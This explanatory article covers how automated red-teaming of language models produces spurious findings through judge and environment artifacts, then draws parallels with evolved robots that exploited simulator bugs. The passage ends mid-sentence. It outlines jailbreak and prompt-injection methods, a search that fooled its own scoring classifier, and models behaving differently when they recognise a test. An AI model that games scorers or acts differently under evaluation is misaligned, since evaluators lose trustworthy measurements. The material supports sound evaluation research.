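# When automated red-teaming finds flaws in its own test: judge and environment artifacts in the search for AI weaknesses

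## How an automated attack search works, and how it can mislead

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes AI red-teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour. For example, a developer might hire people to spend a week trying to get its chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. If they succeed, the developer has a flaw to fix before release.

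Much of the work on language models concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user finds an input that gets round the restrictions the developer placed on the model's output. For example, a model that refuses a plain request for a phishing email may write one when the request is put inside a short story. A prompt injection exploits the way applications assemble their input. An email assistant pastes the text of incoming messages next to its developer's instructions, so an attacker can send a message that contains other instructions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a jailbreaking user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. To test for a jailbreak, somebody has to read the model's reply and decide whether it is harmful, whereas testing for a prompt injection usually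 requires building a fake inbox or bank and seeing what the model does in it.

Skilled people are very good at finding attacks. On a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues tested, human contestants together succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. But people are slow and expensive, and a developer may want thousands of attempts on every new version, so a lot of red-teaming is now automated.

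### One round of the search

An automated search has four parts. The target is the AI system under test. The attacker is the algorithm or model that proposes inputs meant to make the target fail. The environment is everything around the target during the test, such as simulated tools, files and websites. The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, and can be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person.

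In each round, the attacker proposes an input. The environment delivers it to the target and records what the target writes and does. The judge reads the record and scores it, and the attacker uses the score to choose its next input.

Nasr and colleagues find that most attacks that adapt to their target repeat the same four steps, which they call propose, score, select and update. In one of their own attacks, a program keeps a database of earlier attempts. Each round, it shows a language model some of the best attempts and a few random ones, along with their scores, and the model writes new variants. A second language model grades each variant from 1 to 10. If it answered only yes or no, nearly every early attempt would get a "no", and the search would be little better than guessing. In another of their attacks, the attacker is a model in training. It gets five tries at a request, with a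 score after each, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make high-scoring moves more likely.

The usual summary of such a run is the attack success rate (ASR). *JailbreakSkill* (2026), which presents one recent attacker, gives a compact definition. Take $N$ harmful requests. The attacker makes $T_i$ attempts at request $i$, and attempt $t$ gets the score $z_{i,t}$. If $\tau$ is the threshold for success, then

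$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1\le t\le T_i} z_{i,t}\ge\tau\right].$$

In words, the ASR is the share of requests for which at least one attempt scored as a success.

Because that formula takes a maximum, an ASR counts goals met, not attacks that worked, so it rises with the number of attempts, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give a chance of $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%, of at least one success. The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which one attack got that many sampled replies per request and the other got one; the reported ASRs were 0.89 and 0.31, respectively. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta. They sent each request 50 times at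 a setting that makes replies very random and got an ASR of 0.83.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a target never misbehaves, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless replies. After 392 independent attempts per request, the measured ASR would be 98%. Real mistakes are not independent, because a judge that gets one refusal right will probably get a similar one right too. The measured ASR would therefore be lower in practice, but it could still be large. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges against human labels, calls this effect implicit judge hacking. It results from repeated sampling, even when nobody designed the attack to fool the judge.

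### The score and the weakness

$S(x)$ is the score an input $x$ receives after the environment runs the target on it and the judge reads the result. $W(x)$ is what the tester cares about, and it equals $1$ if $x$ exposes a real weakness in the target and $0$ otherwise. The search maximises $S$ without using $W$.

A spurious finding is an input with $S(x)\ge\tau$ and $W(x)=0$. The opposite error is a missed weakness, with $W(x)=1$ and $S(x)<\tau$. The precision of a search is the share of its scored successes that are real, or $\Pr(W=1\mid S\ge\tau)$. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly separate the judge from an "oracle", roughly the verdict an ideal expert would give on the reply, and stress that testers want conclusions about the oracle. $W(x)=1$ also requires that a real adversary be able to send $x$ and that the target respond the same way in real use.

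How bad can precision get? Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, compute it from three quantities: the share $\pi$ of attempts that truly succeed, the chance $\eta$ that the judge flags a true success, and the chance $\phi$ that it flags a harmless reply. Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta+(1-\pi)\phi}.$$

For the simple pattern-matching judges that come with most red-teaming tools, they estimate $\eta$ at about 0.9 and $\phi$ at about 0.3, and they consider $\pi=0.05$ realistic. With these values, 50 out of 1,000 attempts truly succeed. The judge flags 45 of those, along with 285 of the 950 harmless replies, so its precision is 45 out of 330, or about 14%.

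Those inputs are rough, but the formula implies that any judge that makes mistakes becomes less precise as the target gets safer and $\pi$ falls. The same judge has a precision of 75% when half of all attempts truly succeed, and about 1.5% when one in 200 does. So a list of findings against a well-defended system needs more checking than a list against a weak one, though most people would probably expect the opposite.

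The formula is also too optimistic for an automated search, because it treats $\phi$ as a fixed property of the judge. That assumption is reasonable when the attempts are a random sample. But a search makes more proposals wherever $S$ has been high, and it cannot tell whether $S$ was high because of a real weakness or a mistake in the test. If weaknesses are rare and the test's mistakes are easy to reach, the search will probably reach the mistakes first, and $\phi$ for its final list can be far higher than the value measured on ordinary replies. Nasr and colleagues call any such score "an imperfect proxy for true success", and they checked all their attacks by hand for exploits of the scoring.

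The general term for this problem is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the score's designer did not intend. It is much older than language models. In the 1990s, robot controllers evolved in simulators exploited the simulators' errors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising machine behaviour, includes a case in which Rainbow Teaming, a jailbreak search, filled its archive with prompts that fooled its own scoring classifier.

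### Where spurious findings come from

An artifact is a feature of the judge or the environment that affects the score but has no counterpart in real use.

Judge artifacts occur when the judge scores a reply wrongly, for example by mistaking a refusal for a successful attack. Suppose a tester asks for help breaking into a neighbour's house, and the target replies that it will not give step-by-step instructions for picking a neighbour's lock. A judge that looks for the phrase "step-by-step instructions" records a success. Noumi and colleagues found this problem in practice. Their red-teaming tool reported many jailbreaks, but when they read the replies, most were well-formed refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) notes that as models change the way they refuse, pattern-matching judges can err in both directions, recording false successes and missing real ones.

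An environment artifact can make a test result misleading even when the judge is right about what happened, so improving the judge would not catch it. For example, a test of a shopping assistant might plant the attacker's text in the shop's own price database, and the assistant might obey the text and buy the wrong item. If nobody outside the company can write to that database, the test has shown only that the assistant relies on the company's records, as it is meant to. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against web agents, includes realistic attacker access as a criterion for judging such benchmarks. To get full marks, a benchmark must limit the attacker to channels an outsider could plausibly control, such as user-written content. A benchmark gets a middle grade if some of its cases implicitly assume more access than that.

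An environment can also distort the target's behavior. For example, an AI assistant in a staged office might find exactly three emails: proof of fraud, a journalist's address, and a note that nobody else will ever act. It leaks the proof. Even if the attacker had no impossible powers and the judge read the log correctly, the same assistant might never do this in a real company, with forty thousand emails mostly about meetings. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) studies automated audits, in which one model simulates a situation around another. Such audits are valid only if the target behaves in the simulation as it would in deployment, and signs that models notice they are being tested suggest a substantial gap between the two. The paper's remedies, which include running the target inside the same software that real users run it in, narrow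 the gap.

This last source of error is the hardest to settle, because doing so requires knowing what the target would have done in another setting. Dharna and colleagues note that a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. The model could just as well behave better in the test than in use, so this error can also hide weaknesses.

### Real for which attacker, and harmful by what standard

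$W(x)$ is undefined without a threat model, which is a statement of what a real adversary could see, change and gain. *AgentSecBench* (2026) assumes that the attacker can write or influence the documents an AI agent retrieves and the outputs of its tools, but cannot edit the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the evaluator or the defence. The attack succeeds if the agent reveals a planted secret, prints a certain marker or picks a forbidden action.

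*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI on how well commercial models resist jailbreaks, lists the system prompt among the parts of the input that an attack can manipulate. Including or excluding the system prompt can both make sense, depending on the attacker. Someone who rents a model through a programming interface writes the system prompt, while someone who plants text on a web page does not. An attack that works only through the system prompt therefore exposes a real weakness under the first threat model but is a spurious finding under the second, even when the target and its reply are the same.

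Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on how harm is defined. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers counted a reply as harmful if it gave some relevant information, even with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions. Timm and colleagues required specific, actionable guidance, and labelled generic or hedged replies as failed attacks. A cautious, partial answer could easily get opposite labels under these two definitions.

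A finding can be spurious even when the judge correctly reports that the target complied, because the request itself may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the set's political activities category, they judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for one and clearly not for two, and they considered the other seven borderline.

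### What the errors cost

Somebody has to read each spurious finding, and Noumi and colleagues estimate that human review makes up most of the cost of a scan once the models run efficiently. If nobody catches the error, engineers repair something that was not broken, and the obvious repair is to make the target or its filters refuse more. Noumi and colleagues describe a developer that tightened a safety classifier in 2026 after an outside report of a jailbreak. The new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, by the developer's account, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. That jailbreak was real, but a repair prompted by a spurious finding can also cause more harmless requests to be flagged, without fixing any weakness.

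Judge errors can also distort rankings. With one attempt per request, the expected ASR is $\eta\pi+\phi(1-\pi)$, so two systems with the same true weakness can get different ASRs if the judge errs at different rates on their replies. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of true successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. They cite an earlier study that found something similar in practice, where judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, for harmful behaviour but rarely made that mistake with other models. Judge errors can also favour some attacks over others, since an attack that makes the target babble may produce more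 false successes than one that leaves its replies readable.

A missed weakness is harder to notice, because it never appears on the list. Noumi and colleagues found one cause in how tools record results. Many tools record an attack as failed when a call fails or a provider's filter cuts off the reply. But a filter is most likely to cut off a reply when the attack is working, so the tools miss some of the most serious cases and the target looks safer than it is. They recommend recording such attempts as a separate outcome, "unscoreable".

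Strict judges miss real jailbreaks too. Timm and colleagues counted a success only when three automated graders all passed the reply, then compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 attempts. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks, rising to 33% in biology. If one attempt in 20 truly succeeds, the formula above gives a precision of about 64%, compared with 14% for the pattern-matching judge. For a developer deciding whether to release a model that knows a lot about pathogens, missing nearly a quarter of the true jailbreaks may well matter more than that gain in precision. The 2.3% also comes from an easy setting, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so no search loop had shaped the replies their graders saw.

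## Evolved robots in the 1990s: exploited simulators and the use of noise

About thirty years ago, roboticists learned that a search loop can exploit the flaws in an imperfect test. Researchers in evolutionary robotics wanted to evolve a robot's control program, or controller, instead of writing it by hand. They started with a population of random controllers, usually small neural networks. A computer ran each one and scored it with a fitness function, a formula that might reward the distance the robot covered without crashing. The computer then recombined the best scorers and added random changes to make the next generation. Nasr and colleagues found the same loop of propose, score, select and update in attacks on language models. The fitness function corresponds to the judge, and the robot's surroundings correspond to the environment.

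Running the loop on real robots was slow. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment that took 65 hours, or 39 minutes for each of 100 generations, to evolve a controller that could drive a small robot around without collisions. Harder behaviours might need thousands or millions of generations. Somebody also has to put the robot back at its starting point for every trial, batteries go flat, and robots that keep driving into walls break. Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*, add that a half-evolved controller can damage the robot or injure a bystander. Most researchers therefore scored their controllers in simulators, which were safe and ran faster than real time.

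In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, Brooks (1991) considered it nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real sensing and movement are hard to simulate. A simulated distance sensor might return the exact distance to a wall, but Brooks argued that a real one returns a fuzzy approximation at best and often something else entirely.

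Such inaccuracies are a bigger problem for evolution than for a human programmer. Someone who writes a wall-following routine by hand will probably never run into most of the simulator's errors. But in an evolutionary run, a controller that benefits from one of those errors scores higher and has more offspring.

### Creatures that exploited bugs

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolution exploiting flaws in simulators. One concerns the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994, which were made of connected blocks and whose bodies and controllers evolved together. Sims's first simulator calculated motion with the Euler method, which advances in short time steps and assumes that speeds and forces stay constant within each step. That works well for ordinary movement, but with very fast movement the errors add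 up. Some of the creatures that Sims selected for swimming twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Creatures selected for jumping exploited a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air when two corners of their bodies touched in a certain way.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated soft robots, whose bodies were made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the long time steps let their lowest cells sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The team had to increase the damping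 on contact with the ground, raise the minimum body size and change how the simulator chose its time step.

Robert Feldt's 1997 case is probably the clearest. He wanted to evolve software for the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly with little mechanical stress. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They worked by applying a force so large that the computer couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, although the same software would have destroyed all three on a real carrier.

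All of these cases are environment artifacts, because the fitness function correctly scored the simulator's output but that output was wrong. Lehman and colleagues group errors in the fitness function separately. For example, Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping creatures, and first measured the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. They had a heavy head on top of a long pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole up while falling over head first.

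Feldt and Krcah both noticed a problem because the scores were too good, and Krcah found the explanation by watching what the creatures did. But looking for suspicious scores is a weak safeguard, because an exploit that improves a score by 10% looks just like progress. Fixing bugs one at a time can also take a long time. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the first result placed every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next result violated another law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

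We can't infer how common exploits were from these stories, because Lehman and colleagues picked them from 90 submissions as a kind of "greatest hits", and people don't submit stories about simulators that worked. But the stories do show that simulators written by competent people contained errors that a search could find quickly. Researchers needed a remedy that did not depend on knowing about each exploit beforehand, and noise was the main candidate.

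### Testing three levels of noise

Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, at the University of Sussex, had argued since 1992 that simulators should include random noise. Real sensors and motors are noisy, so a simulator without noise is inaccurate. They also thought that adding more noise than the real robot has, which they called an envelope of noise, might blur the simulator's other errors. A controller that could cope with the blurred simulator might then cope with reality too.

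In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested these ideas on a Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. The eight infrared sensors around its body detect nearby objects and can also measure ambient light. The team measured how the real robot's motors and sensors responded in various situations and fitted equations to the results. This gave them a fairly accurate simulator in which they could change the noise without changing anything else.

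They evolved controllers for two tasks. In obstacle avoidance, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena with four cardboard cylinders in it. The fitness function was

$$F=V\left(1-\sqrt{D}\right),$$

where $V$ is the sum of the wheel speeds over the trial and $D$ measures how much the robot turned more to one side than to the other, with both scaled to a standard range. The formula has no term for collisions. The arena was cluttered enough that a robot could keep going fast and fairly straight only by avoiding things. In light seeking, the robot started at one end of a 110 by 70 cm arena, facing in a random direction, and had to drive to a desk lamp at the other end. Here the fitness was one divided by the sum of the squared distances to the lamp at each time step, so a robot that got close early scored well.

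The team tested three levels of noise for each task. One simulator had no noise, one had "observed" noise, with the standard deviation the team had measured on the real robot, and one had noise with double that standard deviation. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, or 30 times in all. Each run started from 64 random networks and included 1,000 evaluations, each consisting of two trials of 20 simulated seconds.

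The team then ran the evolved controllers on the real Khepera. They gave each controller two marks out of ten, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

| Task | Noise in the simulator | Average quality in simulation | Average match with the real robot | Lowest and highest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Zero | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4 to 8 |
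| Obstacle avoidance | Observed | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7 to 9 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5 to 8 |
| Light seeking | Zero | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4 to 8 |
| Light seeking | Observed | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6 to 10 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2 to 7 |

On both tasks, simulated and real behaviour matched most closely when the simulator had as much noise as the real robot. Controllers evolved without noise generally made the real robot move more erratically than the simulated one, while those evolved with double noise mostly made it move less erratically or respond less. The correspondence varied by degree, and Jakobi and colleagues never saw a controller whose real behaviour bore no similarity to its simulated behaviour. This was better than Brooks had predicted, although they note that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than many other robots.

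Two of the controllers show how a search can exploit the amount of noise in a simulator. The first evolved with zero noise. It drove the simulated robot around the arena, turning exactly ninety degrees each time, in a loop it could repeat forever without hitting anything. The network was effectively blind on one side, but that didn't matter as long as the robot stayed on the loop. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly more or less than ninety degrees. It could not settle into the loop, and it hit objects on its blind side.

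The second network evolved for light seeking with double noise and got a 2 for its match. It used a light sensor on each side of the robot to drive the opposite wheel. If the light was to the left, the left sensor drove the right wheel and the robot turned left. When the robot faced the lamp exactly, both sensors were only just lit. The network sorted sensor readings into bands, and at that angle the readings were never both high enough to drive the wheels at the same time. In the double-noise simulator, however, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings out of the lowest band, so both wheels turned together and the robot moved forward. The fluctuations on the real robot were too small for this, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away from it into the rear wall.

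So simply adding noise isn't a safe remedy, because a search can exploit the noise like any other part of the environment.

Pooling the two tasks gives ten controllers for each noise level, with an average match of 5.9 for zero noise, 7.9 for observed noise and 6.1 for double noise. The advantage of observed noise over zero noise is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to luck alone in the evolutionary runs. The difference between zero and double noise is far too small to be meaningful. Among the light seekers, leaving out the one controller that scored 2 would raise the double-noise average to 6.25, above the zero-noise average.

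A bigger worry is that the authors gave the marks themselves. Two of them had publicly argued for noise, and they describe no blinding. They say an objective score might be possible, but they could not see what it would look like. The explanations of the two failed controllers seem more convincing than the averages, because they identify a mechanism that anyone could check in the network.

### Why matching the real noise is hard

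If a simulator should have the same amount of noise as the real robot, its designer has to know both how much noise the robot has and what kind. Simulators usually added independent noise to each sensor. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, placed two real light sensors an inch apart and recorded both once a second for a minute. Each ran on its own circuit board and battery, so a shared power supply could not explain any similarity. The correlation between their readings was 5% with a light bulb one foot away, 85% with the bulb two feet away, and 98% in a dim room with no lamp. A network that averages two sensors to cancel out their noise would therefore do better in a standard simulator than on a real robot in dim light, where both sensors err in the same direction.

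Meeden then evolved light-following controllers with two kinds of noise, one purely independent and the other split into a shared part and an independent part, and repeated each condition ten times. At an overall noise level of 5%, the controllers evolved with split noise reached a final fitness of 0.795 on the real robot, compared with 0.763 for those evolved with purely independent noise. This difference was small, and it became statistically significant only after the controllers had evolved further on the real robot. At a noise level of 10%, the two kinds performed about equally well.

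Sofge and colleagues report that John Grefenstette and colleagues had earlier found too much noise to be better than too little, because noise encourages more general solutions. That would favor erring toward more noise when the right level is unknown. The Khepera results neither confirm nor refute the finding, because zero noise and double noise did about equally badly.

Even on the Khepera, Jakobi and colleagues had trouble simulating how the sensors' infrared and ambient-light modes interfere with each other. They expected their approach of careful measurement to become less feasible quite quickly as robots interacted with their surroundings in more complex ways. Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff argued in 1996 that an accurate simulator of a complex robot would take so long to build and run that it would lose its advantage over the real robot.

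### Jakobi's method

Two years after the 1995 Khepera experiment, Jakobi proposed a way to get reliable controllers out of inaccurate simulators. The Khepera experiment tested whether the robot behaved in reality as it had in simulation. For this method, Jakobi instead counted a controller as having crossed the reality gap if it reliably did its task on the real robot, whether or not the details matched. For example, a robot that should drive to a lamp passes if it does so every time, even if it wobbles more than it did in the simulator.

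A simulator can include only some features of the world, and it will model those inaccurately. Jakobi's main observation is that these omissions and inaccuracies matter only if the controller depends on them. The method has three steps, which aim to prevent this dependence.

1. **Choose the base set.** The designer writes down which interactions between the robot and its surroundings are sufficient for the task, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals and how an infrared sensor responds to a wall. These interactions are the base set, and the simulator has to model them. Everything else in the simulator that a controller could detect or use is an implementation aspect. The designer had to fill it in somehow to make the simulation complete, but its value is arbitrary.

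2. **Vary every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next.** The variation has to be large enough that a controller that depends on an implementation aspect will sometimes fail. The only controllers that score well in every trial are then the ones that ignore these aspects. Jakobi calls such controllers base set exclusive.

3. **Vary the base set slightly from one trial to the next.** The designer usually has a rough idea of how inaccurate the model is, and the variation should cover at least that range. A controller that does well across slightly different versions of the wheels and sensors will probably also do well with the real ones. Jakobi calls such controllers base set robust.

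The line between the base set and the implementation aspects can be quite fine. Suppose a real sensor always returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points at a dark wall, but the designer doesn't know how the values are distributed within that range. The range belongs to the base set. The simulator also needs a rule for choosing a value within the range, such as always returning 7 or picking a number at random. That rule is an implementation aspect, so the designer should vary it from trial to trial.

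In symbols, let $\theta$ stand for all the settings of the simulator in one trial, and let $f(c,\theta)$ be the score of controller $c$ under those settings. An ordinary simulator uses a single $\theta$ throughout, and the search maximises $f(c,\theta)$. Jakobi's simulator draws new settings for each of $n$ trials, and the search maximises the average

$$F(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(c,\theta_i).$$

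Suppose one controller scores 80 under any settings, while another exploits a quirk and scores 100 when the quirk is present and 20 when it isn't. The exploiting controller wins if the quirk is always present, but if the quirk is present in a third of the trials, that controller averages about 47 and loses.

This also explains what went wrong in 1995. The double-noise simulator was random from moment to moment, but its noise level was the same in every trial, so in the formula that level was part of a $\theta$ that never changed. The light-seeking controller could not predict any single fluctuation, but it could rely on fluctuations of a certain size to continue. If the noise level had varied between trials, the same controller would have jittered in place in the quiet trials and lost to controllers that could drive forward without the noise. Jakobi still includes noise within each trial,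 at about the real level, because real sensors are noisy. That noise is part of the base set, so its level should also change a little between trials.

Variation only works if a controller goes through several trials before the computer decides whether to keep it. Lehman and colleagues describe a case that shows what can happen otherwise. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

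Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now varied at random whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster in the main environment. Its chance of passing ten independent tests would have been about one in a thousand. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment.

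### Two trials of the method on real robots

Jakobi first tried the method on a task that needs memory. A Khepera drives down the stem of a T-shaped maze and passes a light on its left or right. At the junction, it has to turn towards the side the light was on.

Jakobi simulated only a straight corridor, not the whole T-maze, in about 300 lines of code with two small tables of numbers. The Khepera's infrared sensors only reach about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the maze they give the same readings as they would in an endless straight corridor. After the simulated robot had driven a certain distance, the program rotated it by ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor. From the robot's position, this looks much like a junction, with a wall ahead and open space to both sides. But the simulated corridor has a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze has the opening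 it just came through.

That section of wall was an implementation aspect. Sensors that pointed at it returned their highest values in some trials, low values in others and random values in the rest, so a controller could not rely on them. The program also varied the width of the corridors between 13 and 23 cm, along with their length, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section. To make the controllers base set robust, it changed the response of the infrared sensors in each trial and added an offset to the wheel speeds, which made a robot that should have gone straight drift along a curve.

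Each controller's fitness was its average score over ten trials. Good controllers appeared within about 1,000 generations, which took four hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi loaded one of them onto a Khepera and ran it 60 times in a real maze, 20 times at each of three corridor widths. It turned the correct way every time, including in the 11 cm corridors, which were narrower than any in the simulation.

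The other experiment used vision. The gantry robot at Sussex is a camera that hangs from a motorised frame, with software that makes it move like a small wheeled vehicle. Its task is to go to a white paper triangle, which is on one wall of a black arena along with a white paper square. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had already evolved controllers for this task on the real machine in about 36 hours. Those controllers succeeded about 80% of the time under certain lighting, but they failed if someone opened the blinds during the day. The group later hung lamps that flashed at different rates, which they called the disco lights, and the same controllers failed completely.

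Jakobi wanted a controller that could work under the disco lights, but did not try to simulate them. The camera returned brightness values from 0 to 15. Under the flashing lamps, a point on a black wall almost always gave a value from 0 to 13, and a point on a white shape gave 14 or 15. The floor and ceiling could give any value. The simulator's model of vision contained little more than these ranges.

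How the values changed within those ranges was an implementation aspect, and the simulator picked one of three rules for it at the start of each trial. Under the first, each point in the image changed at random moments, every two seconds on average. Under the second, the values changed only when the robot turned. Under the third, all points on the black walls shared one value throughout the trial, and all points on the white shapes shared another. A controller therefore could not rely on the values flickering, staying constant, or matching a particular shade of dark. The simulator also shifted the camera's angle and the corners of the shapes between trials, because the real camera looks into a mirror that is slightly warped and misaligned.

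This run took nearly 6,000 generations and about 12 hours, and would have taken more than three years on the real machine. The evolved controller turned the robot in a tight circle until the triangle came into view and then drove towards it. Under the full disco lights, the robot reached the triangle 98 times out of 100 when it was on the right and 97 times out of 100 when it was on the left. One of the five failures happened when Jakobi blocked the light while polishing the rails. Three others started from the position furthest from the triangle, and Jakobi thought the robot would almost certainly have got there with more time.

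### How much this proves, and where the method stops working

The success counts are impressive, but each comes from a single network. Sixty successes in 60 runs suggest that this T-maze controller works at least 95% of the time, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the method produces such a controller. Jakobi reports that similar networks evolved consistently in simulation, but tested only one network in the maze and one on the gantry. He also ran no comparison with the variation between trials switched off. The gantry controller did far better than earlier ones evolved on the real machine, but it also used a different network design, so the new simulator may not account for all of the improvement.

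Jakobi had started with the earlier network design to make the comparison fair, but repeated runs produced no reliable controller. Jakobi concluded that those networks probably could not cope with so much uncertainty, and replaced them. The method's main drawback is that the variation that makes a successful controller more trustworthy also makes one less likely to evolve. When a run fails, the designer may not know whether the variation was too large, the search was too weak, or the base set left out something the task requires.

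Even when it works, the method prevents a controller from using any feature of the world that the designer didn't think of, including useful ones. Jakobi accepts this limit in exchange for controllers that don't depend on the peculiarities of one setting. Adrian Thompson's work with electronic circuits, which Lehman and colleagues describe, shows both sides of the trade-off. Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip, without a simulator, to tell two signals apart. It worked perfectly and used subtle electromagnetic effects that a human designer would not have considered. But it also depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip and on the temperature of the laboratory. Using real hardware avoids a simulator's artifacts, but an evolved circuit can still depend on the peculiarities of the chip and room it evolved in.

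Choosing a base set can also be hard. A year later, Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, evolved a walking controller for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. Simulating everything such a robot can do, including colliding its legs or dragging its belly on the floor, would have been extremely difficult. Jakobi modelled only successful walking, on the grounds that a good controller never gets the robot into the other situations. Some of the physics was absurd. A leg in the air could still push the robot along, although it pushed less the higher it was. But the fastest way to move in this simulator was to lift the legs that were swinging back into position and press the others down, which is also how to walk in reality. The behaviour Jakobi wanted scored highest, so there was little to gain from exploiting the bad physics.

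Jakobi says the evolved controllers worked on the real robot, but gives no success counts because the robot had no sensors to record how its legs moved. Jakobi also warns that the shortcut may not help with many robots and tasks. The designer must know roughly what success will look like, and success must be easier to model than failure.

Jakobi considers identifying the implementation aspects the most difficult part of making them unreliable. Most of them are accidental by-products of how somebody wrote the simulator, and they can be hard to spot. The wall behind the robot in the T-maze was easy to spot because Jakobi had put it there deliberately, but the bugs in Lehman and colleagues' collection were harder to see. Cheney's team could have varied their simulator's time step between trials, which would have made robots that needed long steps to sink into the floor unreliable, but they would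 have had to suspect the time step first. Feldt's overflow would probably have survived a good deal of variation, because changing the weight or speed of the aircraft does not change how a computer stores large numbers. Random variation only protects against the artifacts that a designer has thought to vary, and the others may not show up until someone runs the controller on a real robot.

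## From 2000 to 2024: checking simulated results against reality

Jakobi ran a controller on the real robot only after evolution had finished. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux, three roboticists in Paris, developed the transferability approach, which tests about ten controllers on the robot during evolution and uses the results to predict where the simulator is wrong.

### Learning where a simulator is wrong

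Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, explain the method with a four-legged walking robot. Its eight motors swing in a fixed rhythm, and two numbers between 0 and 1 set the gait. Fitness is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds. In ten runs of evolution purely in simulation, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm. On the real robot, the same gaits averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some transferred fairly well and others hardly moved the robot. The team attributes the gap mostly to the feet, because simulators are bad at modelling how feet slip and an unstable gait magnifies small errors.

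Because a gait had only two settings, the team could map nearly all the possible gaits. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one that mattered. A search in simulation could easily end up on a peak in one corner of the map, where the real robot barely walked. But in another region, gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the real robot. The simulator was accurate there, so a search that stayed in that region would not need a better simulator.

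The transferability function is the tool for staying there. It takes a description of a controller and returns a score for how closely simulation and reality agree about it. Nobody can afford to measure that for every controller, so the search uses a prediction, and maximises two things at once:

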